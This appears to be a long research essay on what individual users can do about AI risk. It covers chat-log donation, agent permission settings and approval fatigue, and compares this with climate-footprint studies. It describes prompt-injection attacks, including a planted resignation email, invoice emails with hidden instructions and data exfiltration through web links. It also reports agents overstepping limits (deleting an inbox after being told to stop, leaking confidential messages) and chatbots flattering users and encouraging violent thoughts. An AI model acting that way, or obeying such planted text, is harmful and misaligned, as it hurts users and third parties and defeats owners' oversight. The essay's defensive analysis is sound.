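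In this framework, a group's share of the data matters more than how many members it has. A thousand people could have a lot of influence on a model trained on 10,000 people's data, but practically none on ChatGPT. Even the 4.5 million participants that QuitGPT claims would make up less than 0.4% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Later studies have looked at several groups acting at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested this on a language model that sorts texts into categories. When two groups worked against each other, one needed nearly twice as many participants as the other to succeed. AI users could easily work against each other too, since the #Keep4o protesters would reward the warmth that critics of sycophancy rate poorly.

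*Sync or Sink* (2025) found that members' mistakes in carrying out a plan can also reduce its effect, so organisers may do better with a small, disciplined group than a large, careless one. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) shows how a group can estimate its chance of success when it knows only part of what other groups are doing. Its tests used artificial data and US census records.

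These experiments differ greatly from the training of a frontier chatbot. They concern models that sort things into categories, where success is easy to define, and the group knows that its data will be used for training. A frontier lab filters its data, mixes many sources and changes its training process from one model to the next. The theory makes it plausible that a large enough group could influence a chatbot, but it gives no reliable estimate of how large the group would need to be.

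Deliberately corrupting the data that a lab trains on is sabotage. It could make a model behave unpredictably for people who depend on it, which wouldn't make the model safer. It would also give labs a good reason to ignore honest feedback.

### Donating chat logs to researchers

Users can also give their chats to independent researchers, who otherwise have to rely on what the labs choose to publish. ChatGPT users can export their whole chat history as a file, and European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their data.

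Donated chat logs have provided some of the most detailed evidence on sycophancy. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The participants volunteered through a survey or a support group. The researchers defined 28 types of behaviour, used a language model to label every message, and compared a sample of its labels with their own.

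Researchers studied chat logs from people who had been through delusions and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. In about a fifth, the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users revealed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die, and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers selected users who had experienced delusions, and the logs aren't proof that a chatbot caused anyone's delusion. But the logs record what chatbots wrote over thousands of messages, which short laboratory tests can't capture.

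Other studies used logs from more typical users. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their histories from OpenAI and shared them with researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used 80 histories from the same collection to examine ChatGPT's memory, and found that only 25 of the 80 people had ever asked it to remember something. ChatGPT also stores facts without being asked. The exported files list the answers each person rated, so outsiders could use them to check whether users are more likely to give a thumbs-up to flattering answers. Until now, only the labs have been able to do this on a large scale.

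People who donate their chat logs aren't typical of all users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. Compared with users who didn't donate their logs, the 237 who did had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more to them, were more often single and reported lower well-being. The researchers adjusted their results for these differences, but a smaller study may not be able to.

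Donating a full chat history gives up more privacy than it first seems, because the history covers so much. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) studied risks to health privacy using logs from 1,252 people, who had donated 202,590 conversations, or about 160 each. A history may also mention a friend's divorce or a colleague's salary, and those people never agreed to take part. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) removed details such as place names from the prompts it quoted, but participants had to accept a remaining risk that their conversations would leak.

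Researchers may later use a donated history for a purpose the donor didn't expect. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers went back to 767 people who had given their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study. They asked for these people's work records from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and compared the two to see who had used ChatGPT to do paid tasks. The new consent form said the team might connect the answers to "prior research records", but it didn't name the ChatGPT histories. A university ethics board approved the study, but some participants may still have been surprised to learn that their old chats could show whether they had done their own work.

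A donor can reduce these risks by choosing a study that allows editing before the upload. The Character.AI researchers wrote a browser tool that let people review and remove messages on their own computers first. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates donated their complete histories for $10 each, and the researchers kept no record of which student supplied which log. Before donating, a person may want to ask who will be able to read the chats, whether other projects may reuse them and whether the donor can withdraw later.

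These studies all examine conversations, and mainly harm to individual users. For frontier AI risk, agent logs would be more useful, particularly those in which an agent ignored a limit or misreported what it had done. If a few hundred people donated their agents' logs, outside researchers could begin to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, although they would need to remove passwords and client files very carefully.

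## Personal rules for using AI and supervising agents

Users can set stricter limits on their own agents now, without waiting for research on agents' logs or needing a lab's help.

### What responsible-use commitments ask for

People who commit to using AI responsibly usually promise some mix of checking answers before relying on them, refusing to use AI for fraud or other harm, keeping up the skills they would otherwise lose, and restricting what agents do on their own.

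The promise not to misuse AI probably prevents very little misuse, because someone planning a fraud won't sign it or won't keep it. Checking answers mainly protects the person who relies on them. Limiting dependence on AI could help a later boycott, because people who can still write a report without a chatbot can more easily join.

OpenAI advises people to switch on only the apps an agent needs for the current task, to stop it if anything looks suspicious, and to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

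### Whether pledges change behaviour

Nobody seems to have tested AI pledges against what people later do, but researchers have tested promises about energy, towels, taxes and smoking.

In the 1970s, the psychologists Michael Pallak and William Cummings asked American homeowners to save energy. Those who agreed to have their names published used less gas than a comparison group, but those who promised privately did not.

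Specific promises also seem to help. Baca-Motes and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment and Behavior Change*, asked hotel guests at check-in to promise to reuse their towels. Guests who made this specific promise and received a lapel pin were over 25% more likely to hang up at least one towel.

The wording of an honesty oath matters in ways that are hard to predict. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people playing a game in which they could cheat on their taxes for money. Ten raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear effect. An older and more famous finding, that people report more honestly if they sign at the top of a form, failed to replicate, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021.

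The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a way to commit to quitting, a savings account whose balance the smoker would lose after failing a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted. But smokers who were offered the account, including those who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who weren't offered it. That is a large effect if it came entirely from the few who accepted.

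The number of people who sign a pledge is poor evidence that it works, because they may already have been behaving that way. A promise like "I will use AI responsibly" is private, vague and impossible to check. A better one would be "My agent may read my email and write drafts, but I send them myself, and my partner and I look at its settings on the first of each month." The software can enforce most of that promise, even when the user is tired.

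### How an agent gets into an account

Meta and OpenAI have brought personal agents to a mass market since September 2026. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, by 21 October, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Muse has a free version. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agent, Dots, reached Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area in December.

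Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after its owner closes the chat, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). To connect an email account, the owner signs in with the email provider and grants the agent access. The provider then issues a digital key that works until someone cancels it. The owner can also log in to a website through the agent's browser, which lets the agent click on almost anything the owner could.

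Within a connected account, permission settings decide when the agent has to ask. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels:

- ask before reading or changing anything
- read freely, but ask before making changes
- carry out low-risk actions without asking
- carry out all supported actions without asking

Choosing a stricter level doesn't disconnect the account. Someone who has stopped using an agent needs to remove the connection itself.

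Meta has put a second system, Sentinel, between Muse and the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the owner, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse can also use stored passwords without seeing them, Fast Company Middle East reports. This makes passwords harder to steal, but a misled agent could still do damage inside an account it is allowed to use.

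Written instructions protect users much less than limits on what an agent has permission to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The messages would have been safe if the agent had never had permission to delete them.

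### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an agent will read, such as an email. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the email as one stream of text. The researcher George Chalhoub told Fortune (2025) that the attack "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

OpenAI built an automated attacker to look for such weaknesses in its own browser agent. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the owner's chief executive. When the owner later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI used this attack to train a more resistant model, but concedes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is "unlikely to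 ever be fully 'solved'".

Criminals have started to use the method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages that the security company Barracuda found. They carried a malicious attachment and invisible text that could make the reader's AI assistant present the message as urgent. Barracuda didn't say how common they were. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched copies of public web pages for known injections and found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away and tricks to improve search rankings, along with some malicious attacks.

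Good models resist most of these attacks. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited strangers to email an agent and try to make it reveal a secret file. The agent received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the file. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below 1 in 2,000. But they weren't fully independent, since the agent worked out that it was in an exercise, and its owner had told it not to reply to emails.

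Some agents are easier to mislead than others. Anthropic paid the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each on several coding agents. None succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with their automatic safety check switched on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded with a similar check and 19% without one. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its choice of test deserves some suspicion, but the results suggest that the owner's choice of model and settings can greatly affect how easily an agent is misled.

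### Harm to people other than the owner

*Owner-Harm* (2026) classifies the ways agents can hurt the people they work for. One is hijacking, in which an attacker controls an agent that has its owner's identity and access. This also endangers the owner's contacts, because they trust messages from an address they know. A hijacked agent could ask them for money, or send them the same hidden instructions for their own agents to read.

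Even when no one has taken control of it, an agent can also harm people who didn't choose its settings. In an experiment for *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers filled an inbox with invented private correspondence and had a stranger ask the agent about it indirectly. The agent passed on secrets about its owner and about a woman who had confided in the owner. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the same concern about the data of an owner's family or employer.

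### One email agent with two settings

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club connects an agent to the club's email. The inbox holds the addresses of 200 members, a few medical notes and the monthly invoice for the courts. Then a fake invoice arrives with new bank details and hidden instructions for the agent.

With the first setting, the agent can only read and summarise. With the second, it can also send emails and pay bills without asking.

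| Possible accident | Read only | Can send and pay |
|---|---|---|
| The summary leaves out an important message | Yes | Yes |
| The summary calls the fake invoice urgent, and the treasurer pays it | Yes | Yes |
| The agent leaks data by opening a web link | Yes, if it can open links | Yes, if it can open links |
| The agent emails the members' medical notes to an attacker | No | Yes |
| The agent pays the fake invoice itself | No | Yes |
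| The agent sends the attack on to all 200 members | No | Yes |

The read-only agent is not completely safe. Barracuda found a real invoice email with hidden instructions for an AI assistant to add to its summary a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The treasurer can prevent this by calling the courts' usual phone number before paying a new account.

An agent can leak private information by opening a link, even if it never sends an email. An attacker can instruct the agent to add the information to the end of a web address and open that address. The attacker's server then records the whole address, including the private information. OpenAI explains that allowing only well-known sites doesn't fully solve this, because many of them can forward a visitor elsewhere.

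The table also assumes that the agent cannot send anything. ChatGPT's setting that lets the agent read freely is looser, because the agent can still ask to make a change and the owner can approve it. A treasurer who taps "Allow" without reading the request is exposed to the accidents in the right-hand column.

The stricter setting is inconvenient if the treasurer sends 200 payment reminders a year. A sensible compromise would be for the agent to write the reminders and the treasurer to read a few before sending them all in one batch. The agent would have no access to payments.

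### How closely people supervise

Most of the data on supervision comes from programmers, who have used agents longest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people eventually stopped paying close attention to what they approved, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. When Claude shows them a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time, so they can be critical when a decision seems worth their time.

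Anthropic also tested attention directly by having a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people probably do better when their own files are at stake.

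People tend to describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours left before a deadline, stopped reading altogether.

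Many users turn off permission requests. In 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This works well for mistakes that someone can undo, but interrupting an agent after it has sent an email doesn't help.

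Yan's study is more relevant to the treasurer because it left out software workers. In August 2026, 113 Americans supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve each action. In another, an AI model handled the safe actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

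| Method | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% |
| AI model passes on risky actions | 54% |
| Own rules | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because 81% of their rules were "ask" rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. The AI model in the second group correctly flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants let almost half of them through. The few "never" rules stopped every action they covered.

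Some people in the rules group joined in a later round without random assignment, and nobody risked real money, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, a user who already knows that an agent should never post in public or delete files has good reason to choose "never" in advance rather than decide when busy.

### Who benefits from a careful setting

The treasurer protects the club's money by removing the agent's ability to make payments, and the members by removing its ability to send messages. Both changes take a few minutes.

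The effect on frontier AI risk is much smaller, because a tennis club's inbox isn't a critical system. The treasurer's settings could matter in an attack that takes over many agents, but the treasurer's agent is one of more than 10 million.

Many people's settings together could matter more if an attack spread from agent to agent. Suppose each hijacked agent that can send email hijacks an average of 1.5 others. If more than a third of agents can't send email without their owner's careful approval, the average falls below one and the outbreak dies out. If the average starts at 3, more than two thirds of agents must have this restriction. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows how ordinary precautions could protect even people who take none. A company could reach most owners by changing a default setting, while a pledge is unlikely to reach even a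 third of them.

### Whether habits can change the defaults

People often keep default settings. In a study of one American company, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 49% of employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% when the company enrolled them automatically. The few people at an AI company who choose an agent's default permissions may therefore prevent more accidents than millions of careful users.

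Default settings may have less influence on people using agents than on people saving for a pension, because an employee can ignore a pension plan for years, while a permission request interrupts the work. Users still switched off Claude Code's permission requests despite its cautious default. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted the automatic check because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks completely.

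Users' habits have already influenced default settings. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for most paying users. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. Anthropic said one of its main reasons was that users were approving actions reflexively. Meta's executives told Axios that too many requests lead people to approve without thinking, so Muse asks only about more sensitive actions. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, which brings it to people who have never written code.

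Careless users therefore helped replace human supervision with automatic supervision, which may have made agents safer. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, although the two kinds of session may have involved different work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets customers leave agents running for longer.

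The effect on loss of control is harder to judge. An automatic check doesn't get tired, but any blind spot it has affects every agent that relies on it. The safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the check, and the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. People who no longer approve anything may also lose the habit of noticing when an agent does something odd. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

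Careful users could also push companies toward safer defaults. Anthropic counts how many people approve requests, write their own rules or bypass the checks, so it can learn from users' settings even if they never complain. If millions of people kept their agents from sending messages or making payments, a company would have a commercial reason to sell agents with those abilities switched off by default. Some programmers already want limits on what agents can access. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The people in Yan's study were less firm, choosing "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules.

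## What climate research found about private and political action

A careful user can change an agent's default settings for one account, but the company can change them for everyone. Climate campaigners have argued about a similar choice for decades. Some ask people to shrink their personal carbon footprints, and others want governments to cut everyone's emissions by changing laws, prices and infrastructure. Researchers have tested whether private climate action helps or hinders political action, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

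### How much one person can cut

A person's carbon footprint is the amount of greenhouse gas their activities cause, usually measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Researchers convert other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. *The climate mitigation gap* (Wynes and Nicholas, 2017) compares how much different personal choices reduce emissions in developed countries, using 148 scenarios from 39 sources.

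| Action | Average saving |
|---|---|
| Having one fewer child | 58.6 tonnes a year |
| Living without a car | 2.4 tonnes a year |
| Skipping a return flight across the Atlantic | 1.6 tonnes per trip |
| Eating a plant-based diet (no meat) | 0.8 tonnes a year |
| Recycling everything possible | About 0.2 tonnes a year |
| Changing the household's light bulbs | About 0.1 tonnes a year |

The advice people get tends to be about the actions at the bottom of this list. Ten Canadian school science textbooks together made 216 recommendations, and only eight were about the four actions at the top.

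The figure for children isn't really comparable with the others. It includes half of a child's future emissions for each parent, a quarter of each grandchild's, and so on down the generations, on the assumption that people keep emitting at historical rates. If governments cut emissions over the next century, the true number will be much smaller. The method also counts the same tonne several times, because emissions from a grandchild's flight appear in the footprints of the grandchild, the parents and the grandparents.

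Giving up a car, one transatlantic flight and all meat would save 4.8 tonnes a year. The average American emits about 16.4 tonnes, so someone who did all three would still emit more than five times the 2.1 tonnes that Wynes and Nicholas give as the 2050 target. Most of the rest comes from things one person can't easily change, such as how power stations make electricity and factories make cement. The real saving may also be smaller, because the comparison leaves out rebound effects. For example, someone who sells a car might spend the money on a holiday by plane.

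Some of the textbooks also suggested voting, signing petitions or writing to officials. Wynes and Nicholas didn't estimate how much these actions reduce emissions, so we can't tell from their ranking whether private or political action does more.

### How an oil company promoted the footprint

The ecologist William Rees coined the term "ecological footprint" in the early 1990s. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the oil industry's public messages, said in WBUR's *How big oil helped push the idea of a carbon footprint* (2023) that BP seems to have coined "carbon footprint", or at least popularized it, in an advertising campaign that ran from 2004 to 2006 and cost more than $100 million a year.

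BP began calling itself "beyond petroleum" in 2000, though it still produced about 1.3 million barrels of oil a day in 2022. Its advertising agency, Ogilvy & Mather, created an online calculator for personal emissions, according to OpenMind's *Deconstructing the Carbon Footprint*. NUVO's *The Truth About Carbon Footprints* reports that people used it more than 278,000 times in its first year. The agency later entered it for a Webby Award, and The Webby Awards' *BP Carbon Footprint Calculator* (2007) lists it under "Lifestyle", alongside sites on gardening and home improvement.

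Benjamin Franta, a researcher on the history of climate science, called BP's carbon footprint campaign "one of the most successful, deceptive PR campaigns maybe ever" in *The carbon footprint sham*. The campaign spread the term, and an oil company has an interest in customers blaming themselves. But the fact that BP paid for the calculator doesn't make its arithmetic wrong, and its popularity doesn't show that it made anyone less willing to support climate laws.

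### The argument against focusing on individuals

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that their own field made a mistake similar to the one BP encouraged. Policymakers using the i-frame (i for individual) try to help people choose better within the existing system, while those using the s-frame (s for system) change the system itself, for example through taxes and regulation. Chater and Loewenstein had long favoured the first approach, but they now think it has produced disappointingly small results and, worse, has drawn attention and support away from larger reforms.

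Recent evidence supports their complaint about small results. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 91 field studies that tried to change people's habits through information, comparisons with neighbours, pledges and other methods that didn't involve money or legal pressure. The original analysis had found a small average benefit. But researchers are more likely to publish a study when they find an effect, and after Hardaker's team corrected for this, the average benefit was zero. When the team left out one family of corrections, the data no longer favoured either a benefit or no benefit.

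The reanalysis also weakens the case for pledges. Across 18 estimates of the effect of encouraging people to reuse towels, the corrected average was close to zero, so the success of the hotel pledge with the lapel pin may not be typical. The ten estimates for commitments in general were too uncertain to show whether commitments work.

All this concerns campaigns that ask people to change. If a person does sell their car, the emissions still fall, whatever persuaded them.

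A practitioner with more than ten years in the field answered Chater and Loewenstein that most such work aims to improve existing policies, not replace them. The two approaches can work together. EOC's *Policy mixes more likely to succeed in fostering sustainable, climate-friendly behaviour* reports a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which combined measures worked better than the best of them used alone. Nudges, which change how a choice is presented without forbidding anything, worked particularly well alongside payments. Chater and Loewenstein's second complaint, that small private steps may reduce support for laws, is more serious because such steps could then do harm even when they work.

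### Private steps that reduced support for a tax

Spillover is the effect of one action on a person's willingness to take or support another. It is negative if, for example, someone who has saved energy at home then feels less need for a climate law.

The best-known evidence of negative spillover comes from Japan. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the country shut down most of its reactors, and a national campaign asked people to save electricity. Roughly four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people. Half of them checked off the energy-saving steps they had taken during the campaign. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, the others either read about the campaign without a checklist or read nothing about it. Everyone then answered a question about raising taxes on carbon emissions.

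People who had filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax. Press accounts don't make clear whether this is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. If half of the others supported the tax, support among people who had filled in the checklist would be about 43% in the first case and 37% in the second. Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't seen it the first time. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) reports that those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with only one very easy action had no clear effect.

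Werfel thinks the checklist made people feel they had done enough. But he randomly assigned the checklist, not the energy saving, so the experiment shows the effect of reminding people of their good deeds just before asking about a tax. It doesn't show that saving energy makes people oppose taxes. Werfel also warned against applying the result to people who spend their lives on environmental causes.

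In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found a similar effect without asking about personal behaviour. They asked people to imagine they were policymakers. One possible policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon, and the other was a nudge that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Some people could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied.

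| Experiment | Support for the tax alone, or asked about first | Support with the nudge available, or asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 70% | 55% |
| Larger repeat | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat stressing the tax's costs | 46% | 38% |
| New sample, costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| Different order of questions | 61% | 43% |
| Different order, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |

The second and third differences are small enough to be due to chance, but all six point the same way. People could choose both policies, and asking about the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge. Offering a nudge for retirement savings left support for the carbon tax at 44%, so people weren't simply reluctant to support two things at once.

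In a last experiment, the researchers found two ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. It rose to 72% if people were told that the nudge would cut only a small part of total emissions, and to 73% if they were told that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes. Neither explanation made the nudge less popular. People seem to have hoped that a painless policy would be enough, until they learned how little it did.

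The choices were hypothetical, and Loewenstein also co-wrote the argument that these experiments support. But other researchers have found something similar. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home were less supportive of climate policy for farming.

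Information about costs can also reduce support. Behringer (2025) told a representative sample of Germans what carbon pricing cost them personally. Most had overestimated what they were paying at the current price and became more supportive when they learned the real figure. But they had underestimated what a higher future price would cost them, and learning that figure made them less supportive. Campaigners can therefore reassure people about costs only if those costs are low.

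### What happens on average

Researchers who pool many experiments find little negative spillover, though it should appear in the pooled results if it were common and strong. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 studies of what happens after people take up one green habit. The table converts the average effects into ranks out of 100, where a person in the middle of the comparison group would rank 50th.

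| What researchers measured afterwards | Average effect, in standard deviations | Rank of the average participant |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to do something else green | +0.17 | 57th |
| Actually doing it | −0.03 | 49th |
| Support for environmental policy | −0.01 | 50th |

*More green than gray* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) updated the first two rows with 38 studies of 26,613 people. It also found that doing one good thing had a small positive effect on people's intentions to do more, which might be zero, and practically no effect on their later behaviour.

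An average effect near zero can result from positive and negative effects that cancel out. Geiger and colleagues found that positive spillover was more likely when a campaign gave people a reason for the first action, left them free to choose and appealed to what is right. Campaigns that used payments or penalties did worse. Someone who takes the bus to save money has no reason to save energy when doing so doesn't also save money.

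Spillover onto policy support also seems to depend on who pays for the policy. In *Moderating spillover* (2021), Sparkman, Attari and Weber found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policies and could increase it. Support fell only when the policy's description put the costs on individuals instead of industry. This fits the Japanese result, since people who had already put up with less air conditioning were considering a tax increase.

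*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting a personal action as a step toward a larger goal. "You've insulated your loft, so now help us change the building rules" is probably safer than "You've done your bit."

### Why people watch what advocates do

Private action can also affect politics by influencing other people. Joseph Henrich's theory of credibility-enhancing displays holds that actions spread beliefs better than words do, because the action would be a burden or a risk for someone who didn't hold the belief. For example, a person who says a wild mushroom is safe is much more convincing after eating one.

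In *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018) tested this on a campaign for home solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Each town had a volunteer organiser who encouraged residents to sign up. Organisers who installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8% more residents than those who didn't. The size of this difference is uncertain, since a near-final draft of the study gave 38% for 56 towns.

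Organisers who installed panels may simply have been more enthusiastic than those who didn't. To check this, Kraft-Todd and colleagues looked at whether each organiser's roof was suitable, since some were too shaded or badly placed for panels. A roof's suitability affects whether an organiser can install panels but has little to do with enthusiasm. The effect remained when the analysis used only the differences in installation that the roofs could explain.

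They then ran online experiments to find out why. In one, people read about an organiser who praised solar power in public. Some learned that he had no panels but had privately said he believed in them, while others learned that he had panels but privately thought them a poor idea. On a seven-point scale, people's interest in installing panels averaged 4.9 after the first story and 2.5 after the second. People therefore seem to care about what an advocate really believes, and to use the advocate's behaviour as evidence of it, rather than being put off by hypocrisy alone.

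An advocate's private life can also affect support for laws. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher who recommended flying less, saving energy at home and one new public policy. In half the versions, the researcher then admitted to having a large house with a high energy bill. Participants rated his credibility, on a scale from −1 to +1, at 0.51 if he used little energy and 0.07 if he used a lot.

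Support for the policies changed much less. When the researcher had the big house, support for five of the six policies tested was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale. Support for renewable energy, the most popular policy, hardly changed, perhaps because an advocate's conduct matters less when people already like the policy.

Advocates with a bad record can recover their credibility by changing their habits. In a second study of 1,772 people, researchers who used to fly a lot or waste energy but had since changed were about as credible as those in earlier work who had always lived modestly. Cutting down on flying was enough.

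### One person in several roles

Footprint calculators measure people's emissions as consumers. Kristian Nielsen, Kimberly Nicholas and colleagues argued in the journal *Nature Energy* in 2021 that people also affect emissions as investors, as members of organisations such as their workplace, as role models in their communities and as citizens. They wrote mainly about people with high incomes or status, who have the most influence in all these roles.

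People in some roles can prevent far more emissions than they produce themselves. If an office manager persuades a firm of 200 employees to replace one transatlantic trip per employee with a video call, the firm would save 320 tonnes, at 1.6 tonnes per trip. The manager would have to live without a car for 133 years to save as much.

Votes are harder to compare, but a rough estimate is possible. The United States emits about 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Suppose one presidential candidate's policies would cut this by 3% for four years, and one vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The vote, which takes an afternoon at most, would then save about 11 tonnes on average, slightly more than the 9.6 tonnes saved by four years without a car. But in a state where one party always wins easily, the chance is so much smaller that giving up the car saves more carbon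 dioxide.

A donation to an effective recipient can do even more. If a gift prevents a tonne of emissions for every $100, giving $240 prevents as much as living without a car for a year. Suppose a campaign with a budget of $2 million raises the chance of passing a clean-electricity law by 1 percentage point, and the law would prevent 100 million tonnes of emissions. The expected saving is a million tonnes, or one tonne for every $2, so giving $240 prevents as much as 50 years without a car. If the campaign raised the chance by only 0.02 percentage points, the same gift would match one year without a car.

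No one can measure a change of 0.02 points in a law's chances, so a donor can't tell from the law's progress whether the money was well spent. The emissions saving from giving up a car is smaller but much more certain, and some people can do both.

### Why AI has no useful footprint

Footprint accounting depends on a tonne of carbon dioxide causing the same warming whether it comes from a car in Ohio or a power station in Osaka. If a million people each emit a tonne less and nobody else emits more, the atmosphere contains a million tonnes less.

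A frontier AI lab trains a model once, and its decisions about testing, safeguards and release then affect everyone. If the model can help design a pathogen, it is just as capable of doing so after one of its million customers leaves. Cancelling a subscription therefore lowers the risk only if it helps change a decision, whereas burning one litre less petrol reduces emissions slightly even if no oil company responds.

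An AI risk calculator modeled on BP's carbon footprint calculator could count a user's prompts and subscription fees, but it would also need an estimate of how much risk each dollar adds. That depends on which lab gets the money and how the lab spends it, and money spent on containing models might even reduce risk. The calculator would also give a translator who uses a chatbot all day a worse score than someone who asked a single question about making a nerve agent. It could reasonably estimate the electricity each prompt uses, but that belongs in the user's carbon footprint.

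Wynes and Nicholas's complaint about textbooks does apply to AI. Official advice to users, such as the U.S. Department of Commerce's training material, concentrates on habits that, like recycling, are worthwhile but do little to reduce the largest risk. Comparing such advice with BP's campaign would be unfair, because someone has to teach people how to use a new tool. A lab would deserve that comparison if it responded to criticism of a dangerous model by telling its customers to write better prompts.

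Political action is also more attractive for AI than for climate because there are only a few frontier labs. A climate law has to cover cars, farms, factories and homes, so almost everyone notices the cost, while a law on AI safety testing needs to bind only those labs. If Sparkman and colleagues are right that private action reduces support only for policies whose costs fall on individuals, people who have cancelled a subscription should have little reason to turn against such a law, though they might if it made chatbots noticeably worse or more expensive.

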